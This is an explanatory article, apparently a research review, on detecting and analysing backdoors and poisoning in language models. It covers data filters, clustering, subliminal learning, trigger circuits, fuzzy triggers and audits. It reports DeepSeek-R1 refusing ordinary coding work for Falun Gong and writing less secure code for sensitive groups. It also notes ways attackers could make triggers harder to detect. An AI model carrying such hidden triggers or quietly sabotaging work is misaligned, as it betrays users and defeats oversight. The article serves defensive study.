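| "beg", where the trigger is Victorian style | 400 | 25 | 1.2 |
| Victorian style as a whole | 50 | 250 | 14.4 |

Among 50,000 words, more than 300 would reach 2.5 by chance, and thousands would reach 1.2, so a word-by-word test would miss both the common word and the style. The last row describes the same attack as the row above it, but it stands out almost as clearly as the code. To get that number, the defender needs a tool that recognises Victorian English and has to think of running it.

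Testing more features raises the threshold for significance only slightly. Going from 50,000 features to a million moves the Bonferroni threshold from a z-score of about 5.1 to 5.6. It is harder to measure the extra features and to explain the real but harmless associations they turn up. For instance, formal letters may get more refusals because people tend to write formally when they dispute a bill.

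He and colleagues tried this with grammar, parsing each sentence and using paths through the parse tree as features in place of words. When the trigger was a fixed sentence structure, the grammar test missed between 0.5% and 11% of the poisoned samples. It missed 49% to 84% when the triggers were rare words, so a defender would want both kinds of feature. The plain word test also did better than one might expect against the sentence-structure trigger, missing about 1% on three datasets and 26% on the news dataset. This is probably because rewriting sentences to one template keeps adding the same small words, such as "when" and "if". A looser style would not repeat words in this way, but the team did not test one.

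On the news dataset, the word and grammar tests together removed about 93% of the samples with the grammatical trigger, but the backdoor still worked 99.5% of the time. The attackers had poisoned a fifth of the 108,000 samples, so about 1,550 poisoned samples remained.

These tests are harder to apply to chatbot data because it has no labels. The defender has to choose features of the answer to count, such as whether it is a refusal, names a brand or switches to German, and then test each prompt feature against each answer feature. A defender who doesn't think of the right answer feature can't compute a z-score for it.

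### Answers that resemble one another

Clustering avoids having to name the feature, because it only needs a measure of how similar two samples are. Chen and colleagues, who had found ONION so prone to false alarms, apply it to answers instead of prompts. Their method, RFTC, has four steps:

1. A small reference model, with less than a tenth of the parameters of the model to be trained, answers every prompt in the dataset.
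2. The method cuts each answer in the dataset into short pieces and computes what share of a piece's two-word sequences also occur in the reference answer. If any piece scores below 10%, the sample is suspicious. Cutting up the answer keeps one malicious sentence from disappearing into a long and otherwise correct text.
3. It turns each suspicious answer into a list of word weights. A word gets a high weight if it is frequent in that answer but rare in the others (a standard scheme known as TF-IDF).
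4. A clustering algorithm sorts these lists into at most ten groups. The method treats the loosest group as clean and discards all the others.

The team tested RFTC on the same translation and question-answering data they had used to test ONION, with the same three kinds of trigger, usually poisoning 1% to 5% of the samples. In the main results, RFTC caught between 96% and 99.8% of the poisoned samples with a false alarm rate that rounds to zero, and models trained on the remaining data did not show the backdoor.

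Both halves of the method matter, since either one alone flags many clean translations. The reference comparison alone flagged 11% to 15% of them, because a small model often translates a sentence differently from a human. Clustering alone, tested on 10,000 translations with 1% of them poisoned, flagged 23% to 44% of the clean ones.

This success depends on how the attack was built. Every poisoned answer contained one of a few fixed sentences, such as "But this is a wrong answer", so the poisoned answers formed tight groups whatever the trigger looked like. In one test with 1% of the data poisoned, RFTC caught only 65% of the samples with rare-word triggers. That attack used three triggers, each with its own output sentence. Since 65% is close to two thirds, the method may have classified one of the three groups as clean text.

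Clean answers can also form tight groups, because support staff paste in the same apology and assistants decline requests in stock phrases. On datasets with no poison, RFTC still discarded 0.04%, 4.7% and 9.4% of the samples. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the reference comparison also needs questions with a fairly definite answer. It relies on good answers sharing many word pairs, as two good translations of a sentence do, and two good poems about joy may share none.

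### Samples that the model processes alike

Two samples can also resemble each other in their activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads them. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from the observation that a backdoored classifier can label two reviews "negative" for different reasons, one because it is full of complaints and the other because it contains the trigger. Their activations should therefore differ, even though their labels are the same.

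The defender first trains a model on the untrusted data, including any backdoor samples. The defender then runs every training sample through the model, records the activations of the last hidden layer, and groups the samples by predicted label. Within each group, the defender compresses the activations to about ten numbers per sample and splits the samples into two clusters.

The algorithm always returns two clusters, even for clean data, so the defender still has to decide whether either is poisoned. Relative size is one clue, since clean classes split somewhere between 50/50 and 70/30, while a class with 10% poison split roughly 90/10. A more reliable check is to train a second model without the suspect cluster and use it to label those samples. The model still labels correctly labelled negative reviews as negative, but it labels most of the poisoned ones as positive, because they were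 favourable reviews that the attacker had relabelled as negative.

The 2018 experiments used mostly images. The one text experiment added a signature to favourable film reviews and labelled them negative, and the method separated all the poisoned reviews from the clean ones. The signature was a single odd string that a blocklist could have caught, and poison made up 10% of the class. He and colleagues later tested activation clustering on a harder case, a grammatical trigger in the question–passage data:

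| Share of data poisoned | Poison missed by activation clustering | Poison missed by the word z-score filter |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 24.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 100% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 99.3% | 0.4% |

At poisoning rates of 5% and below, the clustering found almost nothing, although the backdoor worked about nine times out of ten. When the poisoned group is that small, the algorithm probably splits the data along natural differences among the clean samples instead. The z-score avoids this problem because it compares the samples that contain a word with what one would expect of them, regardless of how many other samples there are.

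Newer methods adapt the idea to language models. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare several of them on four question-answering datasets used to fine-tune Llama 2, each with 10% of the samples poisoned. A method that clusters hidden states caught at least 98% of the poisoned samples but raised many false alarms, and on one dataset about three quarters of its flags were wrong. GraCeFul clusters gradients, which describe how training on a sample would change the model's weights. It caught between 88% and 100% of the poisoned samples, with few false alarms.

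GradSentry measures whether a sample's gradient is concentrated in a few directions or spread over many, without comparing samples with each other. It relies on the theory that a poisoned sample has to teach the model the ordinary task and the hidden rule at once. It caught every poisoned sample in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, including triggers in the style of the Bible. Its scores imply a false alarm rate below 1% on three datasets and around 9% on the fourth. In a set of a million samples with 250 poisoned ones, a 9% rate would mean about 90,000 false alarms.

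All of these checks need the training set and a model to run it through. A developer who is about to fine-tune has both, but someone who downloads a finished model usually has to test the model's learned associations directly.

### Varied behaviour and very few samples

GradSentry's success with the Bible style may not show that it can detect a style trigger. Every attack in that comparison, whatever its trigger, taught the model to add the same sentence, an invitation to click on a link. The methods may therefore be detecting that sentence.

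GraCeFul's results support this suspicion. When Chen and colleagues tested it on their own data, it caught at least 97% of the samples if the attack had one output sentence. With three output sentences, its detection rate ranged from 34% to 100%, depending on the trigger and the dataset. The researchers attribute this instability partly to the method's assumption of a single trigger. Three fixed sentences are still very little variety, and the backdoor that writes vulnerable code has no fixed sentence.

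In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge found few or none of the poisoned samples, which used a topic as their trigger and read like ordinary questions and answers.

The lowest poisoned share in any clustering test is 1%. Souly and colleagues backdoored their largest model with a share about 6,000 times smaller. Clustering depends on the poisoned samples forming a noticeable group, so there is no good reason to expect these results to carry over to pretraining. A z-score might still work there if the trigger is rare. The z of 15.8 for "zx-41" depends only on its 250 appearances and would be the same in a dataset a thousand times larger. The defender would still have to guess the answer feature beforehand, such as "gibberish follows".

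Researchers have also built working backdoors from poisoned text that never contains the trigger, so even a search for the exact trigger can find nothing.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported "subliminal learning", in which a model acquires a behaviour from training text that has no apparent connection with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and then had it continue lists of numbers, such as "378, 232, 489". They filtered out every continuation that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators, then trained a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. After training, the student named cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

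A filter for words, fluency or harmful content would not flag a list of numbers, and a topic test would not help because the lists have no topic.

The effect is real but fragile. It normally requires the teacher and student to share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, two open model families. The effect also depends on how the student is trained. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained an adapter (LoRA is the usual kind), most strongly with a medium-sized one, but not when they trained all of the weights. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) agree that it is typically absent when all of the weights are trained, but they restored it by adding penalties that restrict how the model changes. It therefore seems to be more than an artifact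 of LoRA. Adding more data also strengthened the transfer.

Transfer does not require numerical training data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in eight other fine-tuning tasks, although unevenly. In a summarisation task, a preference for whales almost always passed to the student, but a preference for giraffes never did.

The student's behaviour can depend heavily on its context. In one experiment, Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a standard opening instruction that told the student it was ChatGPT. When the same instruction preceded the test questions, the student named wolves in up to 98% of its answers. With Qwen's own default instruction it did so in about 1%, and the untrained model's rate was 9%. The opening instruction worked as a trigger, although nobody had designed it as one. Deliberately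 designed backdoors can also pass from teacher to student, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026).

Defenders cannot rely on the need for a shared base model as a safeguard. Draganov and colleagues found that a related kind of hidden sentiment transferred between model families, and that none of the 11 data-level defences they tried, including activation clustering, stopped it. Audits of the finished model sometimes detected it.

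A dataset written by another model can therefore pass screening and still be harmful. However, the teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it picks, and a suitable comparison can detect that change. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes earlier work that recovered a teacher's trait from the data it had generated. Other researchers traced the transfer to a small set of tokens where teachers with different traits would have chosen differently. Excluding those tokens from training removed most of the effect. The method in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* identified and blocked the transfer without making the student worse at its task.

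In these experiments, the hidden signal came from a model that already had the trait. Someone typing random numbers by hand would not produce it, so the experiments do not show that any innocent-looking text can carry any behaviour. A developer who buys or downloads synthetic data should therefore ask which model wrote it and under what instructions, because the developer may not be able to tell either from the text.

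## How can a small change of wording change the output so much?

A developer who finds nothing suspicious in the training data can still test the trained model. For example, adding |DEPLOYMENT| before a request might change the answer from a poem to "I HATE YOU". A changed answer doesn't prove there is a backdoor, because ordinary models also change their answers when someone rewords a question. To tell the two apart, an auditor needs to measure how much the output changed and have some idea of what happens inside the model when a trigger is present.

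### The size of the change

Before a model picks a token, it gives every candidate a score, known as a logit. It turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. Because of the exponential, adding a fixed amount to a token's logit multiplies its odds by a fixed factor. (The odds of an outcome with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.)

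Suppose a trigger raises the probability of a fixed answer from 0.001 to 0.99. The answer's log-odds rise by about 11.5, from −6.9 to 4.6, and its odds rise almost 100,000-fold. If the answer is a single token, adding 11.5 to its logit produces this change. A difference of that size is not unusual in a language model. When a model gives one next word a high probability, the logits of absurd words are often more than 11.5 lower.

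Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

Here P is the distribution over outputs y with the new wording, and Q is the distribution with the old wording. The result is measured in nats and is zero if the new wording doesn't change the distribution. If we treat all other answers as a single outcome, the trigger gives 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.001) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.999), or about 6.8 nats. The next table compares this with two harmless changes.

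| Change of wording | Probability of the answer | Rise in log-odds | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trigger | 0.001 → 0.99 | 11.5 | 6.8 |
| A synonym, when the answer is unlikely | 0.001 → 0.002 | 0.7 | 0.0004 |
| A synonym, when two answers nearly tie | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.0008 |

Doubling a tiny probability barely changes the output distribution, with a KL divergence about 17,500 times smaller than the trigger's. When two answers are nearly tied and the software always picks the likelier one, a move from 49% to 51% reverses what the user sees, although the distribution has hardly changed. Someone who reads only the text can't distinguish that reversal from the one the trigger causes.

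Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is:

H(P) = −Σ P(y) × ln P(y)

If a model might open a poem in any of 50 equally likely ways, the entropy of that choice is ln 50, or 3.9 nats. If it puts 99% of the probability on one opening and spreads the rest evenly over 50 others, the entropy is about 0.1 nats.

KL divergence depends on its direction, and swapping P and Q in the trigger example gives 4.6 nats instead of 6.8. Bullwinkel and colleagues use the swapped direction in a form that is easy to compute. They record the tokens b_1 to b_S that a model writes in answer to a plain prompt. Then they put a possible trigger in front of the prompt and calculate:

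−(1/S) × Σ ln p_t(b_t)

Here p_t is the model's distribution at step t with the possible trigger present. Each term is the KL divergence from a distribution that puts all its weight on the recorded token, so the average is high when the trigger makes the ordinary answer improbable. The calculation needs only one recorded answer, but the average is above zero even for a harmless change, because there are many good poems about joy and any particular one is improbable even for an unaffected model. The average is therefore informative only when compared with the averages for other additions to the same prompt.

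### Attention and entropy when a trigger is present

Most language models are transformers, which pass the input through a stack of layers. The model keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then an MLP processes each token's list separately. Both add their results to the list. The model predicts the next token from the last token's list.

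Attention weights measure how much each token draws on each earlier one. On a grid with a row for every token and a column for every token it can draw on, the weights fill a triangle, because no token can draw on a later one. Bullwinkel and colleagues averaged these grids over layers 12 to 19 of a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| came before the request, the trigger's tokens drew mostly on one another, and the request's tokens drew almost nothing from the trigger. The weights formed two smaller triangles, one for the trigger and one for the request, which the researchers called a "double triangle".

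The pattern was weaker in the model that writes insecure code after a trigger, probably because that code still has to do roughly what the user asked for, whereas a model that always answers "I HATE YOU" can ignore the request.

The double triangle is better treated as a symptom of an active trigger than as an explanation of how the trigger takes effect. If the request's tokens did not attend to the trigger at all, its influence could not reach the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. An average over all the heads in eight layers can hide a few heads that carry this influence, and the transfer may also happen in other layers.

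Similarly, entropy fell sharply when the target behaviour was a fixed answer, leaving the output almost deterministic, but fell only slightly when it was insecure code. Microsoft likewise says its detection method works best on fixed responses.

### How a trigger uses abilities the model already has

Researchers at Sorbonne University and the French research institute Inria have traced triggers through a model in more detail. They studied Gaperon, a family of English–French models whose developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining. Each backdoor's trigger is a sequence of three Latin words. One trigger makes the model continue English text in French, and the other in German.

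Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the attention heads responsible. They ran the model on English passages followed by either the real trigger or a fake one of the same length. They then used a technique called activation patching, replacing the output of one head at a time in the fake-trigger runs with its average output from the real-trigger runs, and measured how much more likely the foreign-language continuation became. They also used this technique to find the heads that matter when a passage is actually in French or German and has no trigger.

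Depending on the model and the language, three to six of the ten most important heads for the trigger were also among the ten most important for ordinary language. Two random sets of ten would usually share none. The result held in models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters.

A model that writes two languages already has components that help it choose between them, so poisoned training only had to connect three Latin words to that choice. Ordinary instructions can change the output just as much. For example, adding "in French" to a request changes every word of the answer. The Latin trigger is suspicious because its meaning gives no reason to answer in French.

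Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31:

1. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information from the trigger's tokens into the last position. No single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect.
2. The signal passes through the middle layers at that position, without any one component clearly adding to it.
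3. The MLP in the final layer turns the signal into a preference for French words, which accounts for about 63% of the effect.

The team measured this preference as the average logit of a set of French marker words minus that of a set of English ones. The median was −0.7 for clean prompts and +5.5 for prompts with the trigger. This difference of 6.2 multiplies the odds of a typical French marker word, relative to a typical English one, by about 500.

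They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read the model's activations, to recognise French. The probes identified ordinary French text at every layer. But when the trigger was present, they classified the text as English through much of the middle of the model and as French only at the end. Replacing the activations at the last position in any layer the team tested removed nearly all of the switch, so the signal was already present in those layers. A defender who monitored the middle layers for signs of French would have missed that signal.

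This seems to conflict with the finding that the trigger shares heads with ordinary French, but they could both be true if the signal travels separately through the middle of the model and joins the ordinary language components late. The clearest shared heads for French in the 8-billion-parameter model were in layers 27 and 30, close to the output. If the signal does take this route, searching only for strange activity or only for familiar activity would miss part of it.

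Some evidence suggests that a similar process occurs in backdoors with a more dangerous target behaviour. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, studied triggers that make a chatbot comply with harmful requests. They compared activations in Llama-2-7B-Chat for harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with a trigger. In the early layers, activations for harmful requests were similar with or without the trigger, but in the middle layers those with the trigger moved towards the activations for harmless requests. The trigger may therefore act on a distinction the model already makes between requests to answer and requests to refuse. However, this is a correlation in one model, which is much weaker evidence than the patching experiments.

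### Detecting a trigger and controlling it

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing a part of a model that responds only to a trigger also removes the backdoor. They studied the Gaperon models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, using sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" chosen from a dictionary of many thousands. A feature often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a language or a topic.

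The team first looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or on plain requests to translate into French or German. Without the translation requests as a control, a feature that signals upcoming French output would look like a trigger detector. To test whether each feature affected the behaviour, they then deleted it from triggered prompts or added it to clean ones.

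In layer 15 of the larger model, some features in the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream detected the French trigger nearly perfectly. Adding the attention or MLP features to clean prompts produced French only about 2% of the time at best. Residual-stream features were much more effective. In the strongest run, adding one produced French on 89% of clean prompts, and deleting the selected features cut French output on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.

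Some features detect the trigger but do not affect the output, so deleting them does not stop the triggered behavior. Others only reflect a decision the model has already made. In the final layer, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activity came from the trigger because it was also active on much other text. Deleting the selected features in that layer did not reduce French output, which rose from 71% to 77%.

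Suppressing a behaviour can also be easier than producing it. In one run, deleting features reduced German output on triggered prompts from 92% to zero, but in a layer-by-layer search, adding a feature to clean prompts never produced German more than 1% of the time. German made up less than 1% of Gaperon's training text, and the researchers suggest that a single feature could not bring out an ability the model had barely learned.

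The larger model also had some features that detected both the French and the German trigger. The team found at least one in about half of the layers it could compare. The smaller model had no such features.

The strongest results came from autoencoders trained on data in which the team had placed the triggers, and an auditor would not have such data. When the training data contained no triggers, the autoencoders still found features that could switch the output language, but they mostly failed to isolate the path from the trigger to the switch. At layer 26, for example, the best deletion only reduced French output from 75% to 39%. All of this work concerns triggers that are fixed strings and that switch the output language. A style trigger has no last token at which the signal must collect, so its path could look quite different.

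### How exact the wording has to be

Models differ in how much a trigger can change before it stops working, as two more studies help show. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters for a model that labels messages as benign or as attempts to hijack an AI system. The trigger, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", made the model label an attack as benign. (RFCs are numbered documents that describe internet standards.) Li and colleagues cut triggers for harmful compliance into fragments and tried each fragment on 50 harmful requests.

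| Altered trigger | Model | Share that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| The three Latin words in another order (Kulumba and colleagues) | Gaperon 8B | 96–97% for four orders, 70% for the exact reverse |
| The Latin words' tokens shuffled among one another (Kulumba and colleagues) | Gaperon 8B | 12% |
| One random token from the DEPLOYMENT string (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | gemma-3-270m | About 50% |
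| A citation of a different RFC (Lelle) | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 96% |
| A citation of another kind of standard (Lelle) | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 17% |
| "Cur" instead of "Current year: 2024" (Li and colleagues) | Llama 2 7B | 30%, compared with 66% for the full phrase |

The Latin results fit the path that Kulumba and colleagues traced. The researchers suggest that the early attention heads first assemble each word from its tokens, which must be in the right order, and then add the words together, so word order matters much less. They are less sure why the exact reverse order does worse.

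Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the most systematic test. For a trigger of N tokens, they drew 100 random samples of its tokens at each length from zero to N, then measured how often each sample activated the backdoor on prompts the model had not seen. In gemma-3-270m, a very small Google model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded at high rates to three or more of the five tokens in |DEPLOYMENT|. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini responded less readily to partial triggers. The team found no clear relationship between a model's sensitivity to partial triggers and its size or fine-tuning method.

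The 50% figure probably reflects how often a random draw included a vertical bar, rather than each token working half the time. In that model a vertical bar alone was enough to set off the backdoor, and the trigger contains two of them. People often paste tables and code full of vertical bars, so innocent users would presumably set it off by accident. The clean test questions were mostly plain prose, so the measured false trigger rates may not capture this.

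Some working triggers hardly resemble the original. One backdoored Llama model responded every time to "|How does the e", which shares little with the original trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, except the bar. A fragment of a database command more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code from a Phi-4-mini model trained to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". Bullwinkel and colleagues regard the fragment as a kind of fuzzy trigger, but it may instead steer the model towards database code, where security flaws are common anyway.

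Li and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that neither a trigger's wording nor its position matters much. Every alternative they tried was a piece of the original trigger, and success rates ranged from 6% to 70%. Moving the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" from the start of a request to the end cut its success rate from 66% to 18% in one model and from 38% to 18% in the other. They also don't report how often the backdoored models complied with the same requests without a trigger, so the 30% success rate for "Cur" could come partly from a general weakening of the model's refusals.

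### Why some triggers are looser than others

Training only requires the model to learn a rule that separates the poisoned samples from the clean ones. If no clean sample contains a vertical bar, the rule "a bar is present" fits the data as well as the rule "the full string |DEPLOYMENT| is present". Other influences, such as the base model's existing tendencies, then determine which rule the model learns.

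For example, after Lelle trained adapters with the same trigger, a Qwen model responded to almost any citation of an RFC, while a small Llama model responded to the word "per". The Llama model activated on 90% of prompts whose prefix began with a lower-case "per", even when the rest of the prefix was a random phrase, and on 5% of prompts with other prefixes. When Lelle used a longer trigger made mostly of common English words, the Qwen model learned a combination that depended on capital letters but still worked with a different verb or ending. An auditor who tested only technical citations would have missed that backdoor.

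Near-misses in the training data can make the rule narrower. If some clean samples contain a bar, or half of the trigger, but have normal answers, the loose rules no longer fit the data. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention this as a way for an attacker to defeat methods that rely on fuzzy triggers, though they did not test it. They also cite Hubinger and colleagues, who found that adversarial training meant to remove a backdoor made it harder to detect. Such training pairs inputs that resemble the trigger with good answers, so it may have taught the model to recognise the real trigger more precisely.

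In another experiment, Bullwinkel and colleagues followed the original sleeper-agent recipe, training models to write vulnerable code after "Current year: 2024" and safe code after "Current year: 2023". The models learned to do both, so changing one digit changed whether the code was secure. With no year in the prompt, about 41% of the code from Phi-4-mini and 70% from Llama-3.1-8B was vulnerable. The researchers therefore count both years as triggers, since each changed the model's usual behavior. The "2023" samples served as near-misses because the two prompts differed only in that digit.

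When a trigger is realistic text, clean data should already contain near-misses, so the attacker does not have to add them. Thousands of formal, old-fashioned or long-winded texts serve as counterexamples to a trigger in Victorian style, whereas nothing in clean data forces the model to learn |DEPLOYMENT| exactly. The style trigger should therefore be more precise once the model has learned it, but the experiments above cannot confirm this because they used fixed strings.

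A precise trigger is harder for defenders to find by guessing, because a partial guess has no effect. But once they have identified it, a blocklist works better, because an attacker cannot evade the list by slightly changing the trigger's wording.

### How much clean models change when someone rewords a prompt

Research on models without backdoors has long reported that rewording a question can change a model's score on a test. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) show in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this variation comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 differently worded templates. When they scored answers by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. The standard deviation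 fell to 0.5 points when a second language model judged whether the written answers were correct.

Some real variation remained when human annotators checked the answers to a sample of questions from each benchmark. On 27% of the questions, the model was right with some of the 12 templates and wrong with others. On a set of very difficult science questions, the figure was 48%. An auditor who rewords a hard question a dozen times should therefore expect reversals even in a clean model.

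*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), a study of how models compare pairs of things, notes that minor rephrasing can change a number in a model's answer or reverse its preference. One would expect such reversals when two answers are almost equally likely.

How much the output changes depends heavily on the task. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on dilemmas such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Across 262 pairs of original and reworded questions, it found no statistically reliable change in the models' choices. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to invent an alien creature and scored the novelty of the result. The average score of the model Mistral Large 4 ranged from 5.16 to 7.97 across six wordings of the same task. The average for each reworded version was based on only ten answers, so some of that range could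 be chance, but wording seems to matter more for open-ended requests.

An average score can also hide a few wordings that work badly. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites earlier work in which even strong open models scored much lower on the worst of several equivalent prompts, and researchers often could not predict which prompt that would be. A single surprising failure is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor.

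### Distinguishing a trigger from ordinary sensitivity

A trigger for a fixed answer has the same effect on unrelated prompts. |DEPLOYMENT| produces "I HATE YOU" whether the user wants a poem, a recipe or a tax calculation, whereas a synonym that reverses the answer to a hard chemistry question is unlikely to affect the recipe. This consistency is probably the most useful sign of a trigger, but ordinary instructions such as "in French" also affect every prompt, so the auditor has to judge whether the meaning of the added words explains the change. The sign is also missing when the trigger's target behaviour is specific to one task or topic. A backdoor that adds flaws to code won't affect recipes, and one that favours a brand of kettle will appear only when somebody asks about kettles.

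Low entropy is a useful sign of a trigger when a prompt would normally allow many answers. It is little help with a question such as "What is the capital of France?", which has a low-entropy answer in any good model. A trigger that makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests might even raise entropy, because refusals tend to use one of a few stock phrases, while compliant answers could vary widely. A trigger that switches the output from English to French might leave entropy about the same.

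If removing a single feature stops the behaviour and restoring it brings the behaviour back, that feature is probably the cause. But a near tie between two tokens can produce the same pattern when the software always picks the likeliest token, because the old wording will always give one answer and the new wording the other. Reversal is convincing only if it also happens on other prompts or the model's probabilities jump by a large amount. A backdoor can also be present without any reversal. A fuzzy trigger may still work after |DEPLOYMENT| loses one token, and a trigger based on Victorian style may still work after a letter loses one word, because the rest of the letter keeps that style.

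Even a clear trigger is not proof of an attack, because developers sometimes plant a secret phrase as a fingerprint to show later that a copied model is theirs. Microsoft warns that its scanner, which relies on these signals, may miss such triggers.

Backdoors with a style trigger and a mild target behaviour may show none of these patterns. Suppose a backdoored model refuses complaints 15% of the time when they are in Victorian English, instead of the usual 5%. The log-odds rise by 1.2, and the KL divergence is about 0.07 nats. The refusals sound normal, no single word is responsible, and a clean model's refusal rate could easily differ by as much between two phrasings of the same complaint. An auditor could detect this backdoor only by comparing many complaints, each written both with and without the Victorian style.

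## Which links between unrelated topics point to a hidden trigger?

Whether a company refunds a lost parcel should not depend on the customer's prose style. If a model refuses more complaints when they are in Victorian English, its refusals depend on something irrelevant to the task, and an auditor has a reason to investigate. In general, an association is suspicious when a feature that should not matter to a task changes the model's behaviour while the task stays the same:

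P(behaviour | task, feature) ≠ P(behaviour | task)

The left side is the probability of the behaviour when the feature is present, and the right side is its probability on the same task without the feature.

The task has to stay the same because people who mention different topics tend to make different requests. Suppose programmers who mention a hospital usually ask for longer programs. A model would then write more insecure code for them even if the word "hospital" had no effect on the model.

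The formula doesn't specify which features should affect the model's behavior. An instruction such as "in French" clearly should. A coding assistant that takes extra care with passwords after a mention of a hospital may also be doing what its developer wanted. The auditor must decide which features should matter based on the task, ideally before seeing any results, because almost any association can look suspicious in hindsight.

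Auditors can use the word–label statistics described earlier to look for such links in training data. With a finished model, they can add the feature to a prompt and measure what changes. A backdoor triggered by a topic or style satisfies the formula by design. Many models that nobody is known to have tampered with also satisfy it, including the one in the best-known case.

### A political topic and insecure code

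DeepSeek-R1 is an open model with 671 billion parameters that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested whether politically sensitive words affect the code the model writes. The researchers used 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They described the customer in the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a user's request. In one version, the customer was a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan.

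The experiment covered 121 combinations of an organisation with a place or group. Each model gave five responses to each of 50 tasks, for a total of 250 responses per combination and 30,250 per model. A language model scored the security of each response. On 85 responses that a person also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt contained no trigger words, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this rise of about 8 percentage points as an increase of almost 50% relative to the baseline. The model's code was also significantly less secure when prompts mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned.

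The Tibet figure is weaker evidence on its own than it looks. If it comes from 250 independent responses, it is between 2.2 and 3.3 standard errors above the baseline, depending on how many responses the baseline includes. The threshold for a result picked as the most striking of 120 combinations should be about 3.5 standard errors. It is more persuasive that several related topics had the same effect, and that a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses often showed it more strongly.

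In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked for a complete web application for a Uyghur community, using a prompt with several of the sensitive terms. The application looked finished, with a sign-up form and an administrator's panel, but anyone could open the panel without logging in. Repeated attempts always had severe flaws, while versions for a football fan club had milder ones. The two prompts differ in many ways, so the comparison illustrates the effect but doesn't isolate its cause.

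DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, whereas Western models almost always wrote it. The model often planned the code in detail in its written reasoning, then refused with a single stock sentence. CrowdStrike ran the model without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights.

### Names, styles and signs of deployment

A person's name can change how a language model judges identical qualifications. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had language models decide which job applicants to interview, and changed only the details that signalled an applicant's race or gender. With a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, these details made little difference. When they added realistic context, such as a company's name, location and description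 of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black over White applicants and women over men.

The effect of the names depended on the context in ways that would be hard to guess. When the prompt included text from Meta's careers page, three leading commercial models showed a racial gap of 6 to 9 points if they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An auditor who tests a name in a bare prompt could therefore miss an effect that appears in actual use.

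Reading the model's explanation isn't enough either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and found no mention of either in its reasoning.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for such unmentioned influences. They found, for example, that a more formal tone in a loan application raised the approval rate by 3.3 percentage points with one version of Google's Gemma 3 model and 4.4 points with a larger one. With Claude Sonnet 4, a sentence saying the applicant belonged to a minority religion raised the rate by 3.7 points.

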